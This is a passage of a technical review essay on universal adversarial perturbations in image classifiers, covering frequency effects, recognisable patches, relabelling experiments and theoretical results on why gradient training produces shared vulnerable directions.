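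Newer research on per-image attacks has not settled which frequencies work best. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports success rates of 79.0% for low-frequency attacks and 82.3% for high-frequency ones on models that process both images and text. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes an attack concentrated in the lowest frequencies, while *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via High-Frequency Augmentation and Hierarchical-Gradient Fusion* (2025) suggests that high frequencies may matter more. In *Frame the adversary*, Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026) still consider it unclear whether attacks should rely on particular frequencies. Universal perturbations could differ from per-image ones, but these results give little reason to expect networks to be most sensitive to high frequencies in general.

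### Why does random noise do so little?

High frequency alone does not make a pattern a strong universal perturbation. Random noise has equal strength at all frequencies on average, so most of it lies above the low range where photographs have most of their energy. Yet at the usual size limit, noise leaves about nine labels in ten unchanged. Zhang and colleagues found that it had very limited influence on the later layers of VGG19.

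The linear theory gives a partial answer. Noise spreads its norm over tens of thousands of waves, most of which have little effect, while a stripe puts nearly all of it into a few. A perturbation has to use the frequencies, orientations and colours to which the network is sensitive. These depend on the filters the network has learned, so they can't be derived from the theory alone.

Frequency also doesn't determine which class the network chooses. Co and colleagues compared two Gabor patterns that caused similar error rates on Inception v3, 61.8% and 58.9%. The first sent 37.8% of the misclassified images to "window screen", while the second sent only 6.0% to its most common class, "quilt". About 90% of the Gabor patterns sent no more than 9% of images to any one class. A texture can evidently disrupt classification without giving the network strong evidence for any particular wrong class.

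The phases of the waves, meaning how they line up, must also matter for perturbations that contain recognisable parts of objects, because the strengths of the waves alone do not determine a shape. One could test how much phase matters by randomising the phases of a universal perturbation while keeping the strength of every wave, then rescaling the result to the original size limit. If the fooling rate stayed high but the dominant label disappeared, frequency would explain why the predictions change, and phase would explain which class they change to.

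## What changes when one perturbation must work on many images?

Most comparisons of universal and per-image perturbations change several things, such as the algorithm, the budget and whether the attack has a target. Park and colleagues kept these the same and varied K, the number of images in the base set. As K grew, the perturbations looked more like the target class to people, but a new network trained on them learned less about recognising real images of that class.

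### One attack, from one image to many

Their main experiments used a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-M10, which groups 60 ImageNet classes into ten broad ones, such as "bird", "feline" and "truck". The network classified 95.7% of clean test images correctly. The attack takes projected gradient steps to lower the average loss for a chosen target class. Setting K = 1 gives an ordinary per-image attack. The ℓ2 budget is 6 with pixel values from 0 to 1, which corresponds to 1,530 on the scale of 0 to 255, somewhat below the ℓ2 budget of 2,000 from 2016.

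The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Both kinds of attack used a nominal step size of 2, but per-image attacks took ten steps, while universal attacks ran for up to 100 passes over the base set. The longer optimisation could account for some of the differences, and running the per-image attack for just as long would show how much.

### Recognisable patches

A per-image perturbation that targets "bird" looks like noise even when magnified. Universal perturbations contain faint animal heads, outlines of cars or mushroom shapes, depending on the target. To test whether these shapes affect the network, Park and colleagues cut 64 random patches of 80 × 80 pixels from each perturbation, rescaled them to equal norm and added each one separately to test images. The patches with the highest targeted success rates were also the easiest to recognise as the target class. Park and colleagues call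 this semantic locality.

The researchers judged by eye which patches were recognisable. Having people name the class of each patch without knowing its success rate would be a stronger test.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024) rearranged the patches in *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation*. They started with an untargeted pattern that ResNet-50 labels "coral", which has coral-like texture in its corners and a plainer centre. Copying a corner into the centre raised the fooling rate from 80.3% to 81.1%, and filling the centre with four copies of a smaller piece raised it to 84.3%. By contrast, Park and colleagues had found that overwriting weak patches of ℓ∞ perturbations with copies of the strongest ones lowered the success rate. The results may disagree because Huang and Guo's group measured the fooling rate, while Park's group measured targeted success.

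Huang and colleagues then optimised a small tile and repeated it across the image. On ResNet-50, a tile 28 pixels wide reached 92.7%. A tiled pattern also satisfies the ordinary budget, so ordinary optimisation could in principle have found the same one. The gain must therefore come from an easier search or less overfitting to the 1,000 photographs in the base set.

The results for VGG19 help distinguish between changing an image's label and changing it to a chosen class. The last two columns of the table are averages over five target classes.

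| Tile width (pixels) | Untargeted attack, fooling rate | Targeted attack, fooling rate | Targeted attack, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 (no tiling) | 82.4% | 61.0% | 28.1% |
| 112 | 90.4% | 79.1% | 48.4% |
| 56 | 92.9% | 77.9% | 40.9% |
| 28 | 86.6% | 70.4% | 8.1% |
| 14 | 83.5% | 64.5% | 1.3% |
| 7 | 79.4% | 64.4% | 0.4% |

Huang and colleagues report that tiles smaller than 28 pixels usually contain nothing recognisable. On VGG19, these tiles still changed the predicted label for most images but almost never produced the target class. Recognisable parts therefore seem to matter much more for producing a chosen class than for changing the label. Small tiles also have few adjustable values (147 for a 7-pixel tile), which could also explain the low targeted success. The smallest tile fooled ResNet-50 less often, with an untargeted fooling rate of 54.0%.

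### Shifting the perturbation

Park and colleagues also shifted perturbations horizontally and vertically, wrapping whatever left one edge around to the opposite edge. They tested each shifted per-image perturbation on the image it was made for, across 256 images, and tested shifted universal perturbations on the same images. After a shift of more than eight pixels, the per-image perturbations succeeded only 10% of the time, which is chance level with ten classes. The universal perturbations became less effective but stayed above chance.

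A symmetry argument explains why. Let T be a shift and v a universal perturbation towards class t.

1. If x is a typical photograph, then so is T(x). The perturbation should therefore work on it, and the network assigns T(x) + v to t.
2. Shifting this whole input back gives T⁻¹(T(x) + v) = x + T⁻¹(v).
3. If shifts do not change the network's answers, it also assigns x + T⁻¹(v) to t.

T could be any shift, so every shifted copy of v should work on x. (The paper writes T(v) instead of T⁻¹(v), which doesn't change the conclusion.) Step 1 fails for a per-image perturbation, because there is no reason to expect it to work on a shifted version of its image. Real networks satisfy step 3 only approximately, so shifted copies of v should be somewhat less effective.

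Park and colleagues describe translation invariance as a human-aligned property, because people also recognise an object wherever it appears. But the argument doesn't depend on what the pattern looks like, and it applies equally to stripes or a checkerboard. The pattern survives a shift because of its universality and the network's own symmetry, so its survival is little evidence that it is meaningful.

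### A street scene inside the perturbation

Attacks on semantic segmentation show in more detail what a universal perturbation contains. A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, for example as road, building or person, so an attacker can choose a whole map of labels as the target. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) attacked a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs. They picked the label map of one street and looked for a single perturbation that would make the network output that map for every photograph.

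The method averages the loss over all pixels and all 2,975 training images. Different pixels can require conflicting changes to the perturbation, so the method ignores any pixel that already has its target label with a confidence above 75%. With an ℓ∞ budget of 10, the network gave 91.0% of pixels in unseen photographs their target label. With a budget of 2, the figure was still 60.9%.

The layout of the target street is easy to recognise in the perturbation. Where the target has buildings and fences, for example, the perturbation consists mostly of horizontal and vertical edges. When the network received the perturbation without a photograph, its output strongly resembled the target map. This result agrees with the logit comparisons for classifiers, in which the perturbation alone had nearly the same effect as the perturbed image.

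Metzen and colleagues suggest that the attack exploits networks' useful tolerance of changes in contrast. A network that recognises a building in fog has to respond to faint edges, and the perturbation adds such edges. This may explain why the network responds to the perturbation, but it doesn't explain why the perturbation's faint edges outweigh the edges in the photograph.

A second attack was designed to hide pedestrians without changing the network's other labels. In unseen photographs, one fixed perturbation removed the pedestrian label from 92% of the pixels that had it, while 86% of the background pixels kept their labels. The network must still have been using the photograph to label the background. A universal perturbation can therefore suppress one kind of content without overriding the rest, which limits how far the dominant-feature explanation applies.

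The street pattern also transferred poorly as a targeted attack. Metzen and colleagues tested it on PSPNet, a different segmentation network, and measured intersection over union (IoU), the area where two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. The pattern reduced PSPNet's IoU with the true labels from 75.8% to 8.8%, but its IoU with the target map was only 9.5%. Similarly, the "sea lion" patterns changed other networks' labels, but not to "sea lion".

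### Learning from the perturbations alone

If a universal perturbation towards "bird" contains bird-like shapes, a network might be able to learn a lot about birds from it. Park and colleagues tested this with the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. They chose the target classes at random, so that a new network could learn about the true classes only from the perturbations.

For the universal version, they added the same perturbation to a batch of images and kept only the images on which it succeeded. They reduced the per-image dataset to a similar size. The network trained with per-image perturbations classified 74.5% of ordinary test images correctly, while the one trained with universal perturbations classified 23.2% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The gap was similar with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 out of 255 (78.7% against 26.5%) and on CIFAR-10 (64.3% against 23.3%).

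Universal perturbations therefore contain some information that helps to classify real images, but much less than per-image ones, at least in a form that a new network learns. Park and colleagues point out that a ResNet-18 with fixed random features can do better than 23.2%.

The accuracy fell well before the base set became large:

| Images in the base set (K) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
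| Accuracy on ordinary test images | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

The figure for K = 1 appears to come from a search over training settings, while the others use one fixed setting. Using a fixed setting probably lowers the other figures by a few points, since the fully universal perturbations reached 23.2% after a search. This difference is unlikely to explain a fall of 17 points at K = 2 or 40 points at K = 16. The perturbations become clearly recognisable only from about K = 64, so most of the useful information is lost before then.

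The number of images matters more than their variety. Accuracy was 23.9% when the base set came from a single broad class, such as dogs, and 27.1% when it came from a single subclass, such as one breed. Park and colleagues also built base sets from altered copies of a single photograph. The resulting perturbations had fainter but still recognisable shapes, and they still worked on other images, though less well. Having to work on many versions of one picture is apparently enough to produce some of the effect.

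Splitting the norm budget between two images cannot explain the 57.1% accuracy at K = 2. That explanation treats a perturbation of norm 6 as two separate perturbations of norm 3, each too weak for a new network to learn much from. But per-image perturbations of norm 3 gave an accuracy of 76.6%, slightly more than those of norm 6. Park and colleagues infer that optimising over several images produces a fundamentally different kind of perturbation. That is a strong conclusion from one comparison at K = 2, especially as the two kinds of attack may have run for different numbers of steps.

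In a separate test that needed no retraining, Park and colleagues computed perturbations on their ResNet-18, added them to images, and gave the images to two other networks, a VGG16 and a second ResNet-18 with different random starting weights. They counted how often these networks chose the target class, using only images on which the attack had fooled the original network. For every class, per-image perturbations transferred better than perturbations shared across images.

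Some of this difference may come from the strength of the attack. A per-image perturbation of norm 6 is far longer than necessary, so it can push an image deep into the target region. A universal perturbation of the same norm fails on some images and may barely succeed on others. It would be fairer to compare perturbations that make the original network equally confident than perturbations of equal length.

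### Does the information come from robust features?

An accuracy of 23.2% is low enough that a weak side effect could account for it. A small perturbation cannot reverse a robust feature, such as the overall shape of an animal, but it can shift the feature slightly towards the target. The new network might learn from these slight shifts across a whole dataset, even if the perturbations contained no non-robust features. Park and colleagues call this robust feature leakage and tested for it in several ways.

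They first repeated the harder variant of the relabelling experiment, in which every image of a class receives the same wrong label. With ℓ∞ perturbations, the new network was right 19.1% of the time, compared with 26.5% when the target labels were random. Some information must therefore come from non-robust features.

They also froze the features of already trained networks and trained only a final linear layer on the relabelled images. Accuracy was 35.0% with features from an ordinary ResNet-18 trained from different starting weights, 26.4% with those from an ordinary VGG16, and 22.3% with those from an adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network should rely mainly on robust features, so its lower accuracy means that leakage does not explain everything. But 22.3% is well above chance and only four points below the VGG16 figure, so leakage could still account for a large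 part of what the new network learned from universal perturbations.

The evidence against leakage is better for the recognisable shapes. Park and colleagues added a universal perturbation towards "bird" to images at increasing strengths. The ordinary network chose "bird" more often as the strength increased, but an adversarially trained network did not respond at any strength they tried. The adversarially trained network did respond to a perturbation with a norm of 30 computed on that network, so it was not immune to universal perturbations. The most recognisable patches also had no effect on it, however much the group amplified them.

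If the bird's head in the pattern were a weak version of a robust feature, amplifying it should eventually have affected the robust network. Park and colleagues conclude that a non-robust feature can still make sense to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reaches a similar view through different experiments, in which a classifier that could use only non-robust features did well above chance on test images where only robust features were useful. The two kinds of feature are evidently entangled, and non-robust ones may be easier to interpret than noisy perturbations suggest.

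### Why would the clearer pattern teach less?

Averaging offers a possible explanation. For a small perturbation, let the gradient at image i consist of a part c that all images share and a part nᵢ that depends on the image. A universal attack follows the average:

(1/K) Σᵢ (c + nᵢ) = c + (1/K) Σᵢ nᵢ

If the image-dependent parts are unrelated, their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. At K = 64 it is an eighth of its original size, and the shared pattern may become visible. The parts that cancel look like noise to a person, but they could contain features that are useful to a network and whose position depends on the image, such as texture along an animal's outline. No fixed pattern can reproduce such features. Useful information would then disappear as K grows, before any recognisable shape emerges, which matches the order in Park and colleagues' results. One could test this by removing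 the shared part from per-image perturbations and repeating the relabelling experiment.

Per-image perturbations may also contain recognisable shapes. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) averaged perturbations of the same photograph across networks. Each average combined 2,700 perturbations, computed on 270 networks with ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph per network. For untargeted perturbations, the average showed a faint, inverted version of the photographed object. People who saw only these averages picked the right class from 20 options with 80.7% accuracy.

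The averaged perturbations also transferred much better. At equal strength, they lowered the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%, whereas perturbations from a single network lowered it to 63.3%. So a perturbation can become more recognisable and more transferable at the same time, and recognisability cannot be what makes universal perturbations transfer poorly. The choice of what to average over seems more important, because averaging over images on one network leaves in place the quirks that averaging over networks removes. The comparison is limited because Menn and colleagues found clear shapes mainly in untargeted attacks, while Park and colleagues studied targeted ones. In targeted attacks the new features were subtler, such as a redder crest on a hen when the target class was cock.

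Universal perturbations may also contain more information than the relabelling experiment reveals. When many training images share a pattern, a network can learn to spot it and ignore any features the pattern shares with real birds. Researchers who try to make data useless for training exploit this effect. Yu (2021) found in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* that a simple linear rule can almost perfectly sort the perturbations used for this purpose by their labels. Artificial perturbations designed to have only this property also worked. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) examined methods that give each class its own perturbation, and found that the trained network's predictions followed the perturbation instead of the image. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) builds on the same finding by designing perturbations that linear models can easily match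 to class labels.

None of these papers studies Park and colleagues' dataset, but the shortcut explanation fits how the dataset was built. Increasing the number of different universal perturbations improved accuracy only marginally, which rules out the simplest version, that the network memorises a few exact patterns. But perturbations towards the same class look alike, so even many of them might provide only one shortcut. The explanation works less well for K = 2, where each pattern presumably appears on only two images, and it doesn't apply to the transfer test. Adding the universal perturbations to clean test images would show whether the retrained network had learned to classify images by them.

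The available theory does not predict a gap. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, study a network with one hidden layer, two classes y = ±1 and training images that are nearly perpendicular to one another. After long training, such a network has a flat decision boundary with normal

w = Σₖ λₖyₖxₖ

where the λₖ are positive weights. An attack with budget ε that moves image xₙ towards label y′ₙ adds

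ηₙ = ε y′ₙ w/‖w‖₂

Now train a new network on the images xₙ + ηₙ with the labels y′ₙ. The sign of the following function gives its decision at a new input z:

Σₙ aₙy′ₙ(xₙ·z) + ε(w·z)/‖w‖₂

The weights aₙ are positive and sum to 1. In the first term, the contributions of the images largely cancel because the labels are random. In the second, each y′ₙ is multiplied by itself and (y′ₙ)² = 1, so all the perturbations contribute in the same direction. The new network therefore recovers the old decision boundary for most inputs.

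In this model, a perturbation depends on its image only through the target label, so the per-image perturbations are two fixed patterns, one the negative of the other. A network easily learns the classes from them. Sharing a pattern therefore doesn't prevent learning when the pattern is the boundary normal. The gap that Park and colleagues measured must depend on something the model leaves out, and the obvious candidate is the variation in a deep network's gradients from image to image.

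The theorem also requires much smaller perturbations than real attacks use, as Kumano and colleagues acknowledge. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) extends the result to wide two-layer networks and allows any data distribution. Both papers explain why training on per-image perturbations works, but neither addresses why training on universal ones works so much less well.

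Park and colleagues' evidence covers a narrow range of cases. They used only targeted attacks with one family of optimisers, and the relabelling results come from ResNet-18 networks with ten classes. They considered the relabelling experiment too demanding to run on the full ImageNet, so for that dataset they show only magnified perturbations, from the classes with the clearest shapes. On CIFAR-10, the optimisation sometimes failed for birds and cats and produced nothing recognisable. Huang and colleagues extend the visual finding to four more convolutional networks, but they too selected examples that people could understand.

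### Many solutions or few?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called a single network's universal perturbations diverse because reordering the base set produced patterns with small inner products between them. Park and colleagues concluded the opposite because their perturbations for one target looked alike regardless of starting point. They also doubt that inner products between pixel values are the right measure of similarity.

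The symmetry argument shows why both observations can be correct. If a pattern of regular stripes is shifted by a quarter of a cycle, its inner product with the original is zero, although anyone would call them the same pattern. If one is a universal perturbation, the other should be too. More complicated textures also lose most of their overlap with the original after a small shift, so a single design can produce many nearly perpendicular universal perturbations.

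An experiment by Park and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They added a penalty that pushed the perturbations to produce perpendicular responses inside the network. The new perturbations contained much the same shapes in different places.

Other measures of how much universal perturbations differ give intermediate results. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) trained a network to produce universal perturbations and found that they had high structural similarity but were not identical. *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* (2018) measured diversity by the labels that images receive after the attack. Training its generator with an added term that rewards diversity increased this measure by 22.5%. Perturbations that lead to different classes differ in a way that affects the network's output, but two that lead to the same class might be shifted copies of each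 other.

Park and colleagues obtained clearly different patterns for "bird" only by training a network to distinguish the six kinds of bird in the class. Perturbations towards the separate kinds showed features such as the outline of a chicken or the neck of an ostrich. The network with one label for all birds was trained on the same kinds of bird, but it is unclear whether an attacker could use it to produce equally varied patterns without the finer labels.

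## Can training alone produce directions that fool many inputs?

Most of these explanations start from a trained network and look for what its weak directions have in common. The curved-boundary theorem, for example, assumes shared curved directions. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) instead derive a shared weak direction from training. They prove that, on data of a certain kind, gradient training produces a small network that classifies new inputs accurately but can be fooled on nearly all of them by perturbations along the same line.

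### Clustered data and a two-layer network

The inputs have d dimensions and fall into k clusters. Each cluster centre μⱼ has norm √d, any two centres are nearly perpendicular, and the points in a cluster scatter around its centre with normally distributed noise. There are two classes, y = ±1, and every cluster belongs entirely to one of them, as breeds belong to "cat" or "dog". The network has one hidden layer of ReLUs, and the sign of its output is the predicted class:

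N(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ max(wᵢ·x + bᵢ, 0)

Training adjusts all the weights by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Many different weights would fit the training data perfectly, and earlier work by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky narrows down which ones gradient flow finds. Once the loss is low enough, the weights keep growing, but their proportions approach those of a stationary point of this problem:

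minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yₙN(xₙ) ≥ 1 for every training example xₙ

Here θ contains all the weights. A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but isn't necessarily the best solution. The goal is to get a large output from small weights, but a large margin in the output doesn't guarantee that the inputs are far from the decision boundary.

The first-order conditions make every neuron a combination of training examples:

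wᵢ = vᵢ Σₙ λₙyₙsᵢₙxₙ

The λₙ are zero or positive, and sᵢₙ is 1 if example n activates neuron i and 0 otherwise. A neuron with positive vᵢ therefore adds positive examples and subtracts negative ones. Frei and colleagues show that the clusters' total weights are all of the same order, so the network is sensitive to a step along any cluster centre, and the effects of small steps along all of them add up.

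Their main theorem applies to training sets with at least k ln²(d) examples, which is enough to include every cluster. With high probability, the trained network classifies almost all new points correctly. But there is also a vector

z = η Σⱼ yⱼμⱼ, with norm at most a constant times √(d/(c²k))

such that x − yz gets a different label from x for almost all new points. Here η is a positive number, yⱼ is the class of cluster j, and c is a lower bound on each class's share of the clusters. If c stays fixed, the perturbation becomes shorter relative to the inputs as the number of clusters grows.

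The same data can be classified accurately without this weakness. Frei and colleagues construct another two-layer ReLU network that is just as accurate as the trained one and withstands perturbations up to √d/8. When the clusters are tight, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is also much more robust than the trained network.

The vector z depends only on the centres and their classes, so it works on every two-layer ReLU network that gradient flow could reach on these data, whatever the network's width or starting weights. This may be one reason perturbations transfer between networks. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, had proved a similar result for perturbations of the training examples. They assumed that the examples were nearly perpendicular to one another, which requires fewer examples than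 dimensions.

### A hundred clusters

Take 100 perpendicular centres of norm 100, 50 in each class, and ignore the noise. Suppose that the network has one neuron per class, which sums the centres of that class:

N(x) = max(Σ₊ μⱼ·x, 0)/10,000 − max(Σ₋ μⱼ·x, 0)/10,000

At any positive centre, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. Subtracting a hundredth of every positive centre and adding a hundredth of every negative one changes the input by 100 perpendicular pieces of norm 1, so the perturbation has norm √100 = 10. It lowers the first term by 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 and raises the second by the same amount. The output is then zero, which puts the input on the decision boundary. The same perturbation moves all 50 positive centres to the boundary.

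The robust network that Frei and colleagues construct has one neuron per cluster, with a threshold:

max(4μⱼ·x/10,000 − 2, 0)

This neuron responds only if the input contains more than half of its centre. The vector of norm 10 changes each centre's contribution by just a hundredth, so it activates no new neurons and reduces the output from 2 to 1.96. To reach the other class, an attacker has to remove half of the input's own centre and add half of a negative one. That takes a norm of √(50² + 50²) ≈ 71, which is half the distance between the two centres. (The output already drops to zero at norm 50, where no neuron is active, but the network does not yet favour the negative class.)

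The table also includes a network with one neuron per cluster but no thresholds. It lists the norm needed to reach the boundary from one positive centre, and the norm of the shortest single vector that reaches it from all 50.

| Network | One positive centre | All 50 positive centres |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per class | 10 | 10 |
| One neuron per cluster, no threshold | 14 | 14 |
| One neuron per cluster, with threshold | 71 | 99 |

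Separate neurons are evidently not enough to stop a small perturbation from fooling a whole class. Without thresholds, an attacker can raise 50 negative neurons slightly, and the network adds up the results. When the neurons have thresholds, the shortest vector that works for the whole class is almost an entire negative centre, so the attacker has to superimpose a genuine example of the other class.

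Each centre could serve here as what Ilyas and colleagues call a robust feature, while the sum of the centres is a non-robust feature. Both kinds of feature classify the clean data perfectly.

### Is the perturbation really universal?

Frei and colleagues call their perturbation universal and say that, "up to sign", it does not depend on the input. The sign matters because the theorem subtracts yz, which adds −z to positive inputs and +z to negative ones. Adding the vector of norm 10 to a negative centre changes the output from −1 to −1.5, further from the boundary. As with the two-class linear classifier, no fixed vector of any length can fool the network that has one neuron per class on both classes.

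The theorem therefore proves that a universal direction exists, but a perturbation with a fixed sign along that direction is guaranteed to fool only inputs from one class. This setting is also a special case of the one the flat-boundary theorem describes, because the network's decision boundary is a single flat sheet near the clean inputs.

More classes would remove most of this limitation. Suppose that the same 100 centres form ten classes of ten, and that each class score is a ReLU of the sum of the class's centres. A perturbation can favour one class by adding 0.09 times each of that class's ten centres and subtracting 0.01 times each of the other 90. This vector has norm 30. For an input from any other class, it lowers the correct score from 1 to 0.9 and raises the favoured score from 0 to 0.9. A slightly longer vector in the same direction sends all ten classes to the same label, for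 a fooling rate of 90%. The theorem does not cover this example, but the example shows how summed features could produce a true universal perturbation with a dominant label.

The perturbation lengths in these examples match real networks less well. In the ten-class example, the shortest perturbation for a single input has norm 22, and the universal perturbation is only about a third longer. In the two-class example, the universal perturbation is the same length as the shortest one for each input. On CaffeNet, the universal perturbation was about forty times longer than a typical per-image one. If real networks add up features in this way, the sums can account for only a small part of what makes each image vulnerable.

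### Why gradient descent adds the centres together

Frei and colleagues' theorem describes where gradient flow ends up, but not what each neuron learns. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, analyse ordinary gradient descent after a finite number of steps. They assume exactly perpendicular centres, a fixed second layer, a small learning rate and very small starting weights. Every neuron that supports class s then approaches the same sum:

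wᵢ ≈ λ Σⱼ μⱼ/‖μⱼ‖², over the clusters j in class s

The proof tracks how much of each cluster's centre a neuron's weights contain. At every step, each training example that activates the neuron adds some of its own centre to the weights, in proportion to how much the loss on that example can still fall. A cluster with a low output has a higher loss, so it receives larger updates until its output is close to that of the others. The contributions of the clusters in a class therefore stay balanced, and no neuron specialises in one cluster. The sum of the centres already separates the classes, so distinguishing clusters within a class would do little to reduce the loss.

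To test this, Li and colleagues trained a network with ten neurons on artificial data with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions. The neurons for each class correlated almost equally with all five of that class's cluster centres. Increasing the number of examples from 1,000 to 50,000 did not change this, so a shortage of data was not the cause. The effect depended on a small learning rate and small starting weights.

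The same pattern appeared when the ten CIFAR-10 classes were divided into two groups of five. However, this experiment used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and retrained only the layers on top, with each class's average feature vector as its "centre". It shows that averaging can occur in the last layers of a deep network, once the earlier layers have formed the features.

### Labelling the clusters

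If the network averages clusters because the labels do not distinguish them, more detailed labels should help, and Li and colleagues prove that they do in their setting. When they train a network to identify each input's cluster, every neuron learns a single centre. Adding up the cluster probabilities within each class then gives a two-class classifier that withstands perturbations of order √d, the best possible up to a constant. The function that turns scores into probabilities suppresses small scores, as the thresholds do.

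The labels alone do not guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues give an example of a network that identifies every cluster correctly but is still vulnerable, because each of its neurons combines its own centre with the sum for the class. Gradient descent happens not to reach that solution. The same training method can therefore produce a fragile or a robust classifier, depending on the labels.

The group also trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch, once with two labels and once with ten. The two-label task was to distinguish odd from even digits on MNIST, and one group of five classes from the other five on CIFAR-10. They tested both networks on the two-label task, and the one trained with ten labels was more robust on both datasets. This is the most realistic evidence for the theory, though training with ten labels could improve robustness for reasons other than separating averaged features.

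On the artificial data, adversarial training also made the neurons more specialised, but less so than training with the detailed labels did, and the resulting network was slightly less robust than the one trained with those labels. Adversarial training worked best with perturbations of norm 40. Half the distance between two centres is about 39, so this is roughly the largest perturbation that any classifier could withstand.

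All these tests used attacks computed separately for each input. A more direct test would be to compute one universal perturbation for the two-label network and another for the ten-label network, and compare their fooling rates on the two-label task. The theory predicts that these rates would differ greatly.

### Changing the activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, keep the coarse labels and change the neurons instead. They replace the ReLU with a polynomial version:

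max(w·x, 0)ᵖ/‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹

With p = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU. For an input of norm 1, a higher p multiplies the ReLU's output by cosᵖ⁻¹ of the angle between the input and the weights, so a neuron responds much less to inputs poorly aligned with its weights.

Early in training, an ordinary ReLU neuron weights all the clusters of its class that activate it equally, so it moves towards their average. With p = 3, the nearest cluster gets much more weight than the others, and the neuron tends to settle on that cluster's centre.

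The exponent p also affects the finished network. In the example with 100 clusters, suppose that each neuron has learned one centre and that p = 3. The attack of norm 10 reduces the correct neuron's input from 1 to 0.99, and its output to 0.99³ ≈ 0.97. It gives each of the 50 negative neurons an input of 0.01, so their outputs total 50 × 0.01³ = 0.00005. With ordinary ReLUs, the total would have been 0.5. Like a threshold, the cube suppresses many small contributions that would otherwise add up.

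Min and Vidal prove that, when the centres have norm 1, the network of averages fails at a radius of about 1/√k, while the network of separate centres withstands perturbations of almost √2/2. These radii correspond to the 10 and 71 in the example. In 2024 Min and Vidal conjectured that training leads to the two networks, and their experiments with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions supported this. Li and colleagues have since proved the ReLU half of the conjecture in a slightly different setting, with the second layer fixed.

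Min and Vidal also trained two-layer networks with 500 hidden neurons on MNIST digits. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under per-image attacks.

| Attack | p = 1 (ReLU) | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| ℓ∞ budget 0.05 | 51.2% | 84.4% | 89.2% | 91.3% |
| ℓ∞ budget 0.1 | 4.0% | 34.6% | 52.2% | 63.7% |
| ℓ2 budget 1 | 30.1% | 64.0% | 72.6% | 77.5% |
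| ℓ2 budget 2 | 0.7% | 10.1% | 16.5% | 23.9% |

The gain is large and reduces clean accuracy very little. But the theory doesn't fully explain it, because these networks were already trained with a separate label for each digit. Even when Min and Vidal trained networks only to tell odd digits from even ones, the neurons did not learn individual digits. The networks with higher p did use a wider variety of hidden features, which Min and Vidal suspect makes them robust. Perhaps each digit contains several clusters, such as different ways of writing a 7, but the experiments do not test this.

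### Deeper networks and real images

Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, prove the other half of their conjecture for p above 2 and a squared loss. Their proof needs starting weights that already lean clearly towards particular centres. Random weights in high dimensions do not, although training from them also worked in the experiments. The starting weights must also be small. Melamed and colleagues had shown that large ones leave the network vulnerable in directions that the data do not use.

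The same paper reports a small experiment on artificial data with 20 clusters. A two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer network, a network with the smooth activation function tanh, and a linear classifier all failed to become robust. A two-layer network with p = 3 came close to the best possible robustness. Depth alone therefore does not prevent the problem, but a four-layer network trained on perfectly round clusters is very different from an ImageNet classifier.

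Later proofs have not covered larger networks. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study two neurons trained on two points, at −1 and +1. Under gradient descent, the boundary converges to the point halfway between them, but after t steps its distance from that point is still of order 1/ln(t). Halving the error reached after 1,000 steps therefore takes about a million steps in total. This slow convergence is a reason for caution about theorems that describe only the end of training, including that of Frei and colleagues. The concern applies less to the result on feature averaging because that result holds after finitely many steps.

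The formal conditions are also very strict at realistic sizes. In the example with 100 clusters, Frei and colleagues' assumption limits the noise to a norm of about 0.24, although the centres are 141 apart. With 150,528 dimensions and noise as large as the centres, even a single cluster violates the assumption. Li and colleagues observed averaging under looser conditions, with noise as large as the centres, with somewhat unequal centres and with centres that were not quite perpendicular.

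A bigger difficulty is that, if the theorem applied directly to pixels, the perturbation z would not look like real universal perturbations. It would be a weighted sum of average photographs, some added and others subtracted. Averaging photographs removes most of their fine detail, so z would consist mainly of broad, blurred areas of light and dark. Real universal perturbations contain textures and parts of objects, and they work almost as well without the lowest frequencies.

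The theory is more plausible for the hidden layers of a deep network, where the activity for images of one class forms clusters. Training could produce sums of features in those layers that respond to many small changes at once, without any smooth curvature in the boundary. In the 100-cluster example, the robust network's boundary has more bends than the other network's. But, as with superposition, a shared direction in a hidden layer does not imply a shared pattern of pixels, so the theorems would also need an account of the earlier layers, such as Khrulkov and Oseledets' finding that some input patterns disturb those layers for most photographs.

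## Do the explanations hold when the model is changed?

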